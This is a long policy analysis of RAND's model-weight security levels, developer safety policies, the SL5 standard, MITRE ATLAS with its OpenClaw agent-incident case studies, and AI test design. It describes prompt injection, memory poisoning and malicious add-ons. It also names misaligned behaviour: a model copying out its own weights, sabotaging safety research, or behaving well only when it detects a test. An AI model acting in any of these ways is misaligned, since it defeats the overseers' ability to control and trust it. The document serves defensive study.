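RAND names the donors behind some of its AI work in its publications. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), an October 2025 report on a series of crisis exercises about AGI, lists philanthropic gifts "made or recommended by" eight donors and advisers: Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Jaan Tallinn, Longview, Founders Pledge, Ergo Impact, Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse and DALHAP Investments Ltd. Longview advises wealthy donors on where to give. Founders Pledge is a charity whose members, mostly entrepreneurs, promise to give away part of what they earn from their companies. Some of the eight names may refer to the same money, since Open Philanthropy recommends gifts that Good Ventures pays for. The report doesn't say how much money came from each donor.

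After naming the donors, RAND repeats that "RAND donors and grantors have no influence over research findings or recommendations." RAND says it protects its research by training staff, screening projects for conflicts of interest, and requiring disclosure. It also has colleagues review reports before publication, and Smith and coauthors thank two of these reviewers by name.

### Matheny's career and RAND's leadership

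Matheny had worked at several institutions that RAND advises. The *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), which the House of Representatives published with a hearing, lists early jobs at Oxford University and the World Bank. Matheny then joined the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds ambitious research for American intelligence agencies, and became its director.

Congress appointed Matheny to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, according to a profile from ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory that does intelligence and security research. He then became the founding director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which started with a grant from Open Philanthropy.

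Matheny served in the Biden White House as deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, and held two related positions at the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. He then became RAND's sixth president on July 5, 2022, succeeding Michael Rich (RAND, 2022). Open Philanthropy made the first gift in the table nine months later.

RAND's *Leadership*, parts of which date from July 2026, still lists Matheny as president and chief executive. The people directly below him have changed. In January 2026 Jim Mitre, a former Defense Department official with no connection to the MITRE organization, became chief research officer. He previously ran the Global and Emerging Risks division and now leads all of RAND's research in the United States and sets its priorities, according to RAND (2026). Matan Chorev took over the division in March.

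The division that runs RAND's National Defense Research Institute also has a new head, Anu Narayanan, who already worked at RAND. Narayanan has worked on power grid cybersecurity and on where to put military bases, and has contributed to studies for the Air Force and the defense secretary's office, according to RAND (2026).

RAND also lists eight former senior federal officials among its 23 trustees, including Chuck Hagel, a former defense secretary, and Janet Napolitano, a former homeland security secretary. The departments Hagel and Napolitano led sponsor all four of RAND's FFRDCs between them.

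### Fellowships at RAND and in government

The training program in the grants table offers fellowships at RAND to bring people into technology policy. Fellows learn policy research while working alongside RAND's analysts, and can then look for jobs in government, at think tanks or at RAND. The program is useful to a field that has many technical researchers but few people who know how an agency writes a rule or how a defense budget works.

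The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a separate nonprofit in Washington, places fellows with expertise in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Open Philanthropy has also been a major funder of this program. By late 2023 Horizon fellows were working at the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security, and in Senate offices that were helping to write AI legislation. Critics have cited these placements and the gifts to RAND in accusing AI safety donors of buying influence in Washington.

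The two programs put fellows in different positions. A RAND fellow can write a paper that recommends a rule, but someone in government has to read it and decide whether to act. A Horizon fellow in a Senate office may be the person who reads that paper, summarizes it for a senator or helps draft the bill. The senator and senior staff can still reject the fellow's advice.

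## RAND's security levels for protecting model weights

RAND (2024) published *Securing AI Model Weights* in May 2024, and private gifts rather than a government contract funded the work. The report proposes five security levels for protecting frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, from theft. Anthropic and Google now cite these levels in their safety policies, and White House documents also mention weight security.

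### What a thief gains

A developer controls a model mainly by keeping it on its own computers. Customers send requests over the internet, and the developer can filter them, look for signs of misuse and close accounts. These measures don't affect a thief who runs a copy of the weights elsewhere. The stolen copy would still have been trained to refuse dangerous requests, but the thief may be able to undo that with further training. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives the removal of such safeguards as a reason for protecting weights.

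Stealing a model can also be far cheaper than training one. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less for about 750 words. A thief would still need suitable computers and the model's architecture (the basic design of its network), but might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

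RAND focused on weights partly because they are easier to guard than a company's other secrets, such as a model's architecture, which an engineer can memorize. Weights can fill terabytes of storage, so copying them takes time and leaves traces, and few employees need to read the whole file.

### How RAND built the scale

The team interviewed 32 experts. Six were information security specialists from national security agencies, 14 worked at frontier AI companies, and four had previously worked at frontier AI organizations. The rest came from the security industry or specialized in insider threats. More than half therefore had experience working for AI developers, which probably made the advice more practical. It also meant that employees of companies that would have to pay for the measures helped choose them.

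The researchers also read security reports, government guidance and existing catalogues of attacks, including two from MITRE. They decided not to organize their work around MITRE's categories, because they wanted to focus on the theft of model weights and avoid extra terminology for readers outside cybersecurity.

They sorted attackers into five classes by "operational capacity", or OC, from amateurs (OC1) to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). Each class can do everything the classes below it can. The team then listed 38 kinds of attack in nine categories:

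- running unauthorized code
- misusing login credentials
- undermining the system that controls access
- bypassing the main defenses
- exploiting weaknesses particular to AI
- reaching isolated data or networks
- entering buildings or tampering with equipment
- compromising suppliers
- recruiting or pressuring people

The team normally listed an attack only if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully. They made exceptions for newer attacks that most commenting experts thought likely, and for a few that several experts said had happened in secret.

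Experts helped score how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They assumed the target was an average technology company with basic protections. Each score reflected whether the weakness would exist, whether the attacker could exploit it, and whether the attacker would think it worth the cost and risk. The team circulated draft scores, held workshops and settled on rough averages. It overruled experts who called an attack infeasible when there was evidence that it had happened.

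The team used the scores to assign defenses to security levels. Defenses against an attack first appear at the level matching the weakest attacker class that scored above 1 for that attack. If an attack scored 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5 across the five classes, for example, the defenses against it would first appear at level 4. Eight of the 38 attacks are like this, infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the stronger two. The team then adjusted the levels by judgment, since some measures work only in combination and a good system needs backups.

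Each score describes a single operation, so a developer that many groups want to rob faces a higher total risk. If each attempt had a 5 percent chance of success, 20 independent attempts would have about a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Experts largely agreed about what weaker attackers could do but disagreed much more about states, the attackers that matter most to defense and intelligence agencies. Many national security experts told the team that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND therefore warned that its scores might be too low.

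### The five levels

Each security level, or SL, corresponds to one class of attacker and includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts, including untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login; access logs; basic staff training |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Weights kept only on servers; mandatory outside security reviews; rewards for people who report flaws |
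| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; approval by several people for sensitive access; an insider threat program |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated weight storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; protection equal to that for top secret intelligence |

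RAND wrote that a system at each of the first four levels could "likely" stop the attacks that level is meant to stop. For SL5, it said only that a system could plausibly be claimed to do so. In 2024, it said reaching SL5 was "currently not possible". Companies would need new equipment and probably help from the national security community.

Costs rise steeply at the highest levels. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. From SL4 on, a developer cannot rely on ordinary software or general-purpose hardware for its most important protections. SL4 also uses confidential computing, in which special hardware protects data even while a computer is processing it. The experts strongly agreed that this was the right next step, though the technology was not yet ready for everyday use.

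Experts disagreed about limiting outgoing data. Some considered limits cheap and extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would badly disrupt legitimate use. How well a limit works depends heavily on the amount of legitimate traffic. A one-terabyte model would take 1,000 days to leak through a connection limited to one gigabyte a day. But a popular service might send out 400 gigabytes of text a day, and a single limit loose enough to allow that would let the whole model leak in two and a half days. The company would need separate, tighter limits on individual machines.

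Experts disagreed about whether the upper levels would work. One view was that SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, and another was that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A company can therefore follow the SL4 list closely and still not know whether it would stop the attackers it is worried about. Some experts also insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, which others called unnecessary or impractical.

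### Placing a developer on the scale

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published enough about its security to show how the scale works. Its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) still lists the controls the company planned in October 2024 for ASL-3, a tier in its own system. Many of those controls were already in place at the time.

| SL3 measure | What Anthropic described |
|---|---|
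| Limited software access to weights | Research tools without direct access to weights |
| Approval by several people | Temporary access that requires a reason, a hardware key and another employee's approval |
| Insider threat program | A formal program, with several clearance levels |
| Decoys for intruders | Decoys that include fake model weights |
| Sweeps for intruders and hidden devices | Both kinds of sweep |
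| Advanced testing by outside experts | Simulated attacks by insiders and through software suppliers |
| Dedicated devices for handling weights | Not mentioned |
| Two independent security layers | Not mentioned as such |

Anthropic's listed measures come close to SL3, but its security goal was narrower. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the threats that ASL-3 should stop. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, and RAND scored each class of attacker by its most capable members. The published protections therefore belong above SL2 and a little below SL3.

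To reach SL3, Anthropic would have to defend against skilled insiders, add a second independent layer of security and handle weights only on dedicated machines. SL4 would be more disruptive. Anthropic would have to isolate the stored weights, use hardware to limit outgoing data, adopt confidential computing, increase the independent layers from two to four and let its security team overrule colleagues who wanted convenience. For SL5, it would have to disconnect the weights from outside networks except when serving customers, and connecting them for that purpose would require equipment that did not exist in 2024.

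This exercise rates a published plan, and the real defenses could be better or worse. A developer has good reason to hide the details from attackers, but that also hides them from the public. RAND did not intend its five levels as a compliance system, and they help only with setting clear requirements. A later RAND report on how nuclear, chemical and health care regulators get companies to follow security rules found that regulators also need capable institutions and ways to verify and enforce compliance.

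### How Anthropic and Google use the levels

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy, without adequate protections, models that could cause catastrophic harm. The next security tier after ASL-3 corresponded to RAND's SL4, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organization GovAI. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, made SL4 a recommendation for the whole industry and dropped the implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Holden Karnofsky, whom RAND had thanked for help with the weights report, led the rewrite.

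The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. The company's own commitments are weaker. It promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for the first kind of model. For the second, it promises ambitious security projects and close monitoring of its internal AI work, but doesn't name a security level.

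Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped to improve its security while others went on, the least careful companies would set the pace. Williams and Freund agreed that this was a real problem. They also pointed out that the old policy had an escape clause and gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger burdensome measures. But they worried that Anthropic would now be more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. On balance, they preferred that Anthropic be honest about its limits rather than make a promise it would not keep.

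Anthropic has continued to work on the measures at the top of the scale. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, according to *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its safety targets. By October the company had built a prototype of its main work processes under extreme security and was measuring how much they slowed down. It had not focused on physical security to match, but planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

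Anthropic's main security target is a broad set of improvements, most of which it aims to finish by July 2027. But Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of top research teams as early as the beginning of 2027. This is one of the situations for which Anthropic recommends SL4, and it could arrive before the company has finished the improvements.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks, though press accounts differed on what it was delaying. Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) described a delay in training, while Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) described a pause in general releases. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that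 chief executive Dario Amodei said the company might wait longer if safety and security had not improved enough by January. Anthropic is evidently still willing to slow down, but a temporary delay does not commit it to reaching SL4 before a model crosses a particular threshold.

Google DeepMind ties the levels to what a model can do. Its April 2026 framework recommends SL4 for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI progress. Models that could greatly help with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction or large-scale manipulation get "Security Level 2+". Google added this level to RAND's scale, and it consists of SL2 plus extra protection against insiders and well-funded non-state groups.

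Google argued against higher security in those cases because the people who would gain most from help with a weapon are unlikely to be able to steal the model. It also argued that society might adapt to AI-assisted cyberattacks with automated defenses, and that more security would slow innovation. The first argument is weaker if a capable thief sells or publishes the weights, because people who could never have stolen them could then use them.

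Like Anthropic, Google says SL4 would do little good unless the whole industry adopted it. Google may also accept less security if similar models have weaker protection, or if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. The outside analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* called SL2+ an improvement but criticized the framework's reliance on Google's own judgment. As of late 2026, Anthropic and Google both consider SL4 appropriate for a model that can automate AI research, but neither has promised to reach it alone.

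### A standard for the top level

RAND had described SL5 in general terms and left engineers to work out how to build it. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, took on that work with about 100 technical participants from AI companies, data center firms and government security. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the task force's first draft, is meant to let AI companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and activate it within six months of deciding to.

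The Task Force wrote the draft's requirements as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. An overlay lists only what an organization must add or change, so a security team that already follows the catalogue can see what else SL5 would require. The Task Force began with measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialized chips.

In this design, the company does its most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the outside world. The machines that use the weights directly are in "weight enclaves", which are still more isolated areas within that network. Each enclave stays within one building and runs only code that the company has tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to keep the weights inside even if the other defenses fail. Staff must carry any data beyond that limit on encrypted storage devices,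 so it might be impossible to train one model across several distant sites.

For buildings, Thiergart and colleagues adapted the rules for the secure rooms where American intelligence agencies handle secret material. They replaced "classified information" with "SL5-protected information", and government security clearances with a private five-tier system. RAND had turned a concern about AI misuse into a scale of attackers, and the Task Force has now written much of the response in the language of government secrecy rules.

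They said they did not know whether private background checks could ever be thorough enough, or whether a company could reliably detect harmful material hidden in training data. The chips are also a problem. For instance, some protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depended on a separate processor, and commercial security designs did not cover physical attacks.

The acknowledgments list security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, though being listed does not imply endorsement. At least three of the people listed had also advised RAND on the 2024 report. This overlap helped the idea spread, but it also means the standard is not an entirely independent check on RAND's judgments.

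### From weights to ideas

In July 2026 RAND extended the approach to secrets it had set aside two years earlier, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examined how to protect them. A thief who stole a good training method would still have to build a model, but might do so much more cheaply.

They found 44 kinds of attack in nine categories and defined five insight security levels, or ISLs, for the same five classes of attacker. Insights are hard to protect because they can be in computer code, a chat message or a researcher's memory, and one person can pass them to another in a short conversation. Limits on outgoing data do little to prevent this.

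Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built the system around compartmentalization, dividing knowledge so few people have all of it. The first two levels mostly extend ordinary company security, and RAND thought most leading developers might already follow many of the practices at the lower levels. ISL3 adds formal classification of information. The top two levels could require isolated buildings, intensive background checks and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

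The report does not specify which insights deserve such treatment, leaving companies to weigh each one's value against the cost of protecting it. This may be harder than deciding whether to protect weights, because a method that makes models more capable may also help researchers understand or control them. Hiding it from rivals could also hide it from safety researchers.

### What the scale clarifies and what it omits

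Before RAND's report, an official who asked whether a company was secure would have struggled to interpret the answer, because general frameworks let each organization define its own security needs. RAND observed that companies could reach very different conclusions about the same threat. An official can now ask which attackers a developer expects to stop, and an engineer can answer with a security level and a list of measures. The policies at Anthropic and Google, and the work on SL5, are good evidence that people find the levels useful.

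When Google refers to a RAND security level, it means the general security goals, not the specific measures. Two companies could both say they were at SL3 after installing quite different protections, and no independent body would have confirmed either claim.

Misalignment fits the scale less well. RAND defined its levels by who might steal a model, but a misaligned model could try to copy its own weights to an outside computer. According to the 2024 critique *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic's original policy used the term "containment", which covered a model's escape as well as theft, while its replacement used only "security". Google acknowledged that RAND had not designed its framework for the risks of misalignment and automated AI research, but called it the most useful reference available.

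A limit on outgoing data works the same way whether a spy or the model itself is sending the weights, and Thiergart and colleagues argued that defenses against states overlap substantially with defenses against misaligned models. Their draft contains nothing specific to misaligned models, though they expect later versions to address them. The overlap is strongest for preventing escape. A limit on outgoing data would not stop a model that stays on the company's servers and quietly sabotages safety research. Anthropic covers sabotage under a separate heading, where it recommends monitoring, restricted access and evidence about the model's tendencies, but does not specify a RAND level.

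RAND also left out models with published weights, since anyone can download them. This was sensible for a report on theft, but it limits what the levels can achieve. If a company protects a dangerous model at SL4 and another developer openly releases an equally capable one a year later, the protection has delayed access to that capability by a year. RAND did say that developers should consider whether a model's risks justify controlling access before they release it, but the scale does not help them judge those risks.

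In its analysis of state attackers, RAND mostly assumes a foreign government that steals in secret, and it warns that companies would find it much harder to defend against their own government. This focus affects politics as well as engineering because it favors secrecy, which can make it harder for outsiders to check a company's claims and for researchers to do safety work. In the SL5 design, for example, researchers who need direct access to the weights to study how a model works must work inside the enclaves, under the strictest rules.

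Better security could ease or intensify a race between developers. If rivals can steal a model, its developer gains little by pausing to make it safer, because someone else may run the stolen copy without waiting. Secure weights would let a leading company use some of its lead to work on safety, but they would also make the lead last longer and therefore more worth winning. Thiergart and colleagues want strong security without much loss of speed. They name a company close to fully automating AI research as a main user of their standard, and such a company could treat SL5 as permission to go ahead.

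In both reports, RAND describes what protection would take and leaves others to decide when it is worthwhile. Anthropic goes further and recommends protection against the strongest attackers outside any credible industry-wide safety regime. It says that those inside one would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. On that view, an agreement between rivals could replace some of the vaults and clearances.

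## MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI and IDA's methods for testing it

RAND's security levels deal only with the theft of model weights. MITRE's ATLAS covers attacks on all kinds of AI systems, from malware filters to chatbots, and defenses against those attacks. IDA's researchers help the Pentagon find out whether its weapons work, which is a different problem because an AI system can fail in the field without anyone attacking it.

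### From ATT&CK to ATLAS

MITRE already ran ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of the ways hackers break into ordinary computer networks. Descriptions of attacks on machine learning were scattered across academic papers, company blogs and conference talks, each with its own vocabulary. In October 2020, MITRE, Microsoft and other contributors compiled some of these attacks in ATT&CK's format as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, according to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide for security staff. MITRE relaunched the matrix as ATLAS in June 2021.

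The catalogue has four main kinds of entry. A tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as stealing passwords. A technique is a way of reaching that goal, and some techniques have variations called sub-techniques. A mitigation is a defense against particular techniques. A case study breaks down one attack or demonstration into the techniques it involved.

One case study comes from Microsoft's security testers, who in 2020 attacked an internal model that automatically allocated cloud computing resources. They sent the model enough queries to build a working copy, searched the copy for inputs it handled badly, and used those inputs to make the real model approve requests it should have denied. ATLAS classifies getting access to the model's answers under the tactic AI Model Access, and preparing the attack on a copy under AI Attack Staging. MITRE created these two tactics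 for ATLAS and took the other 14 from ATT&CK, because people attacking AI systems often start with stolen passwords, as other intruders do.

### How an attack gets into the catalogue

Anyone can propose an entry, and outsiders supply much of the material. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents (AI systems that can take actions such as sending email or running code), worked with MITRE on the first 14 techniques and sub-techniques for attacking agents. The entries drew on Zenity's research and other published work.

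MITRE requires less evidence for ATLAS than for ATT&CK. *Contribute*, MITRE's page of instructions for people who want to add to ATT&CK, rules out hypothetical techniques, laboratory demonstrations and anything seen only in red-team exercises, in which friendly testers play the attacker. ATLAS also includes realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Industry Leaders Expand Threat Informed Defense to AI Enabled Systems* (2024). Researchers often find attacks on AI before criminals use them, so a rule as strict as ATT&CK's would have left out much of what defenders want to know.

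In September 2025 MITRE began to label techniques by the evidence behind them. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels of maturity.

| Label | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique worked in a research or academic setting |
| Demonstrated | It worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic AI system |
| Realized | A real attacker used it in a real incident |

In one case study of a realized attack, attackers fooled a facial recognition system used by a foreign tax authority, with losses of more than $77 million, according to MITRE (2023). The labels describe evidence rather than harm, so a technique that has only worked in a laboratory could still be more dangerous than a realized one.

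Even the lowest label requires someone to have made the attack work. This requirement makes ATLAS easier for a skeptical official to trust, but excludes dangers that would need a more capable model than any that exists. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticized ATLAS for relying on documented attacks instead of anticipating future ones. Many AI safety researchers worry mainly about future models, so much of their work could not be included in ATLAS.

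### Growth and the move to agents

ATLAS has grown quickly, especially since the autumn of 2025. The table combines counts from MITRE (2021) and MITRE's 2025 release notes with later ones from CyberDefenders, Vectra AI (*MITRE ATLAS explained*) and Kumar (*MITRE ATLAS Framework 2026*).

| Release | Date | Techniques | Including sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 | June 2021 | 30 | 47 | 13 |
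| 5.0.0 | September 2025 | 66 | 112 | 33 |
| 5.1.0 | November 2025 | 84 | 140 | 42 |
| 2026.05 | May 2026 | about 101 | about 170 | 57 |
| 2026.09 | September 2026 | not listed separately | 208 | not listed |

Kumar's figure of 208 appears to include sub-techniques. If so, the catalogue nearly doubled in a year. MITRE tagged 139 of the 208 entries, about two-thirds, as relevant to agents.

Part of the increase comes from new kinds of AI and part from more people looking for attacks, so the count is a poor measure of danger. ATLAS had 26 mitigations in September 2025, and EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026) counted 35 in August 2026. That is an increase of about 35 percent, compared with about 52 percent for techniques and sub-techniques together. One mitigation can work against several techniques, so the gap does not necessarily mean that more attacks lack a defense.

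Much of the recent work on ATLAS came from Secure AI, a project started in June 2024 by MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which is nonprofit and privately funded. The project's partners have included Microsoft, Intel, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Verizon and several security companies, according to MITRE (2024). Private money has therefore paid for a good deal of ATLAS, as it has for RAND's work on AGI, even though MITRE is best known for its federal research centers.

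These companies see attacks early because they use AI heavily or sell protection for it. A bank wants help with the systems it runs, and a security company benefits when a catalogue that customers trust lists the threats its products address. Neither has much commercial reason to study how a future model might escape human control.

By May 2026 Secure AI had contributed to more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). The project team also moved ATLAS to monthly releases, whereas MITRE updates ATT&CK about every six months. The team made it easier to submit entries and to filter techniques by maturity, and wrote procedures for rehearsing attacks, beginning with prompt injection against company chatbots. In prompt injection,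 an attacker gives a model instructions that override its owner's, sometimes by hiding them in a web page or email that the model reads.

Reviewers have disagreed about how well ATLAS covers agents. In December 2025, Cisco's report found gaps, particularly in how ATLAS covers coordination between agents. Three months later, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) compared several frameworks and counted attacks that exploit trust between agents among ATLAS's strongest areas. It also described ATLAS's coverage of threats to models and their supply chains as the most comprehensive among the catalogues it reviewed.

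Cisco's report also pointed out that ATLAS does not prescribe controls or rules for governing AI. A companion report called SAFE-AI partly fills this gap by matching ATLAS threats to NIST SP 800-53, the government catalogue of security controls that the SL5 Task Force also used. An agency's security team can look up an unfamiliar attack on AI and find a control it already knows how to install and audit.

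### The OpenClaw investigation

MITRE turned incidents into advice in its work on OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own devices and connect to their messaging accounts and other services. OpenClaw can make decisions and complete tasks without constant supervision. MITRE (2026) examined four incidents dated between January 25 and February 3, 2026, and published its findings on February 9.

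In the first, a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed on the public internet. The researcher could use them to read passwords for connected services and could get the agent to run commands by chatting with it. In the second, researchers placed an add-on with hidden malicious instructions in a public registry. In the third, a single click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the user's computer. In the fourth, a web page inserted lasting instructions into the agent, so that an attacker could keep sending it commands.

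MITRE wrote a numbered case study of each incident and broke it into steps. The case study of the exposed control panels matches ten steps to ten techniques, according to PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution*, a third-party copy that uses OpenClaw's earlier name. MITRE then compared the four chains of steps, recorded the weaknesses that made each technique possible and looked for defenses.

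| Weakness | Technique | Maturity | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could reach files, passwords and the network without approval | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | Demonstrated | Restrict the permissions of the agent and its tools |
| Add-ons ran with all the agent's privileges | AI Supply Chain Compromise | Realized | Restrict tool permissions |
| The agent stored its user's commands and text from the web in the same way | AI Agent Context Poisoning | Demonstrated | Protect the memory, separate components, keep logs |
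| Text shown to the agent could turn off its security features | Modify AI Agent Configuration | Demonstrated | Still under investigation |

Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, wrote that the comparison was meant to find "chokepoint techniques" that attackers rely on. Blocking one of these can stop several attacks. Prompt injection, misuse of the agent's tools and changes to its configuration appeared most often. MITRE had no mitigation yet for configuration changes, one of the points where its advice would have helped most.

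The investigation took about two weeks from the first incident. MITRE identified seven new techniques, although security researchers, not criminals, had carried out all four attacks. OpenClaw's community has since drafted a security analysis, *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, organized around the catalogue. This is good evidence that developers find the format useful, though the draft does not show which weaknesses they fixed.

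### Alignment as a defense against attackers

Some AI safety ideas have entered ATLAS in altered form. In 2024 the Secure AI team added a mitigation called "Generative AI Model Alignment", which means training a model to follow policies on safety, security and content. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) defines a mitigation as something that can stop an attack technique from working, so alignment in ATLAS is a way to make a model harder for attackers to misuse. AI safety researchers usually use the word more broadly, to mean that a model has the right aims whether or not anyone is attacking it.

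The two meanings overlap when an attacker removes a model's safeguards. The British bank Standard Chartered, a partner in the project, helped identify the danger that someone with access to a model's weights could switch off its alignment and use it to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Much the same worry led RAND to write about protecting weights.

In its OpenClaw investigation, MITRE listed as a weakness that OpenClaw used an outside company's language model without checking its "safety alignment", and classified this under supply chain attacks. It recommended controlling access to stored models and data. That could prevent an intruder from tampering with a model, but it wouldn't reveal that the developer had trained a misaligned one.

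### Misbehavior without an attacker

Suppose a company asks an agent to free up storage space and the agent deletes the only backup of an important database. If a hidden instruction on a web page caused the deletion, it falls under the ATLAS technique Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation. If the agent deleted the backup on its own, the company loses the same data, but there is no adversary whose goal the catalogue could record.

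The catalogue fits poorly if an analyst treats the agent as the adversary, because most of the tactics describe how an outsider finds a system, gets in and gains privileges, and the company has already given the agent its access. Some of the defenses would still work. For example, MITRE recommended human approval for destructive actions by OpenClaw, and a person who has to approve a deletion may catch a bad one whether an outsider or the agent itself is behind it. Logs and narrower permissions also help in both cases.

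The expansion to agents has mostly added ways for people to exploit them. ATT&CK is moving in the same direction. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes an October release that added techniques focused on AI or assisted by it, along with a breach of Mexican government infrastructure in which a human attacker used AI as a tool.

Researchers outside MITRE have tried to classify misbehavior that starts with the model. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for misaligned agents, borrows the "fraud triangle", a theory that people commit fraud when they feel pressure, see an opportunity and can justify the act to themselves. The benchmark sorts the circumstances of an agent's misbehavior into perceived threat, perceived opportunity and reasoning. The comparison suits an agent that, like a dishonest employee, already has access to the systems it misuses. But a theory of why people commit fraud may not explain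 why a model does something similar.

MITRE's program for sharing reports of AI incidents comes closer to filling the gap than ATLAS does. MITRE launched the program in October 2024 and invited reports of "attacks or accidents", so incidents without an attacker are in scope. Anyone can submit a report, and MITRE passes anonymized information to a community of trusted contributors. *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) describes plans for the following year that similarly covered "attacks and failures".

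MITRE compared the program with two others it runs, a public list of software flaws and a database for aviation safety. The aviation comparison is more useful for AI safety, because airlines learn a great deal from mistakes and near misses where nobody intended harm. Colter and colleagues described the program as a place to share incidents relevant to AI assurance, the work of gathering evidence that an AI system does what it should.

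But they built the reporting format on an existing standard for cybersecurity information, and they considered "attacker" one of the vital details. The database can include accidents, but an accident can become an ATLAS technique only if someone works out how an adversary would cause it. Because MITRE shares the reports only with trusted members, outsiders cannot easily tell how many concern accidents.

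### Reliability as a question of test design

Weapons testers have always dealt with failures that no enemy caused. In the Pentagon, they report to the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which Congress created in 1983 because it doubted it was getting an independent account of how weapons performed. IDA has long supplied the office with technical experts and analysis, and its researchers have also worked on how to test autonomous and AI-enabled systems.

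Testers have to turn a worry that a system is unreliable, or might do something unintended, into questions they can answer with a trial. They must decide what the system should do and under which conditions, what counts as a failure, and how much evidence is enough. Suppose, for illustration, that they want to show that a drone misidentifies vehicles less than 1 percent of the time. If the true error rate were exactly 1 percent, the chance of *n* independent trials without an error would be 0.99 to the power *n*. This falls below 5 percent at 299 trials, so 299 trials without an error would support the claim with 95 percent confidence.

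If the testers planned to allow one error, they would need 473 trials. To show an error rate below one in a thousand, they would need 2,995 trials without an error. The Pentagon could run that many in a simulator, but hardly with real aircraft, and simulator results are reliable only to the extent that the simulator matches conditions in the field.

The choice of test conditions matters as much as the number of trials. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather, four kinds of vehicle, three levels of light and three levels of radio jamming make 720 combinations. A well-designed test can include every pair of conditions, such as fog and heavy jamming, in 25 trials, but it may still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions coincide. Covering every set of three would take at least 80 trials.

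This method works well for ordinary unreliability and doesn't require an adversary. An official who hears that a system is "unsafe" can ask how often it failed, where, and how confident the testers are. The method is harder to apply to unintended behavior, because testers can only plan to count failures they have thought of. They also need people watching for anything strange, and enough time in realistic conditions for it to occur. After developers retrain a model, some of the old evidence may no longer apply.

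Misalignment could undermine this calculation, which assumes that the system behaves in the field as it does in the test. A misaligned model that could recognize a test might behave well until the test ended, so 2,995 perfect trials of the same kind would prove very little. Testers would need other evidence, such as unannounced checks during normal use or studies of how the model works internally.

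### The cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

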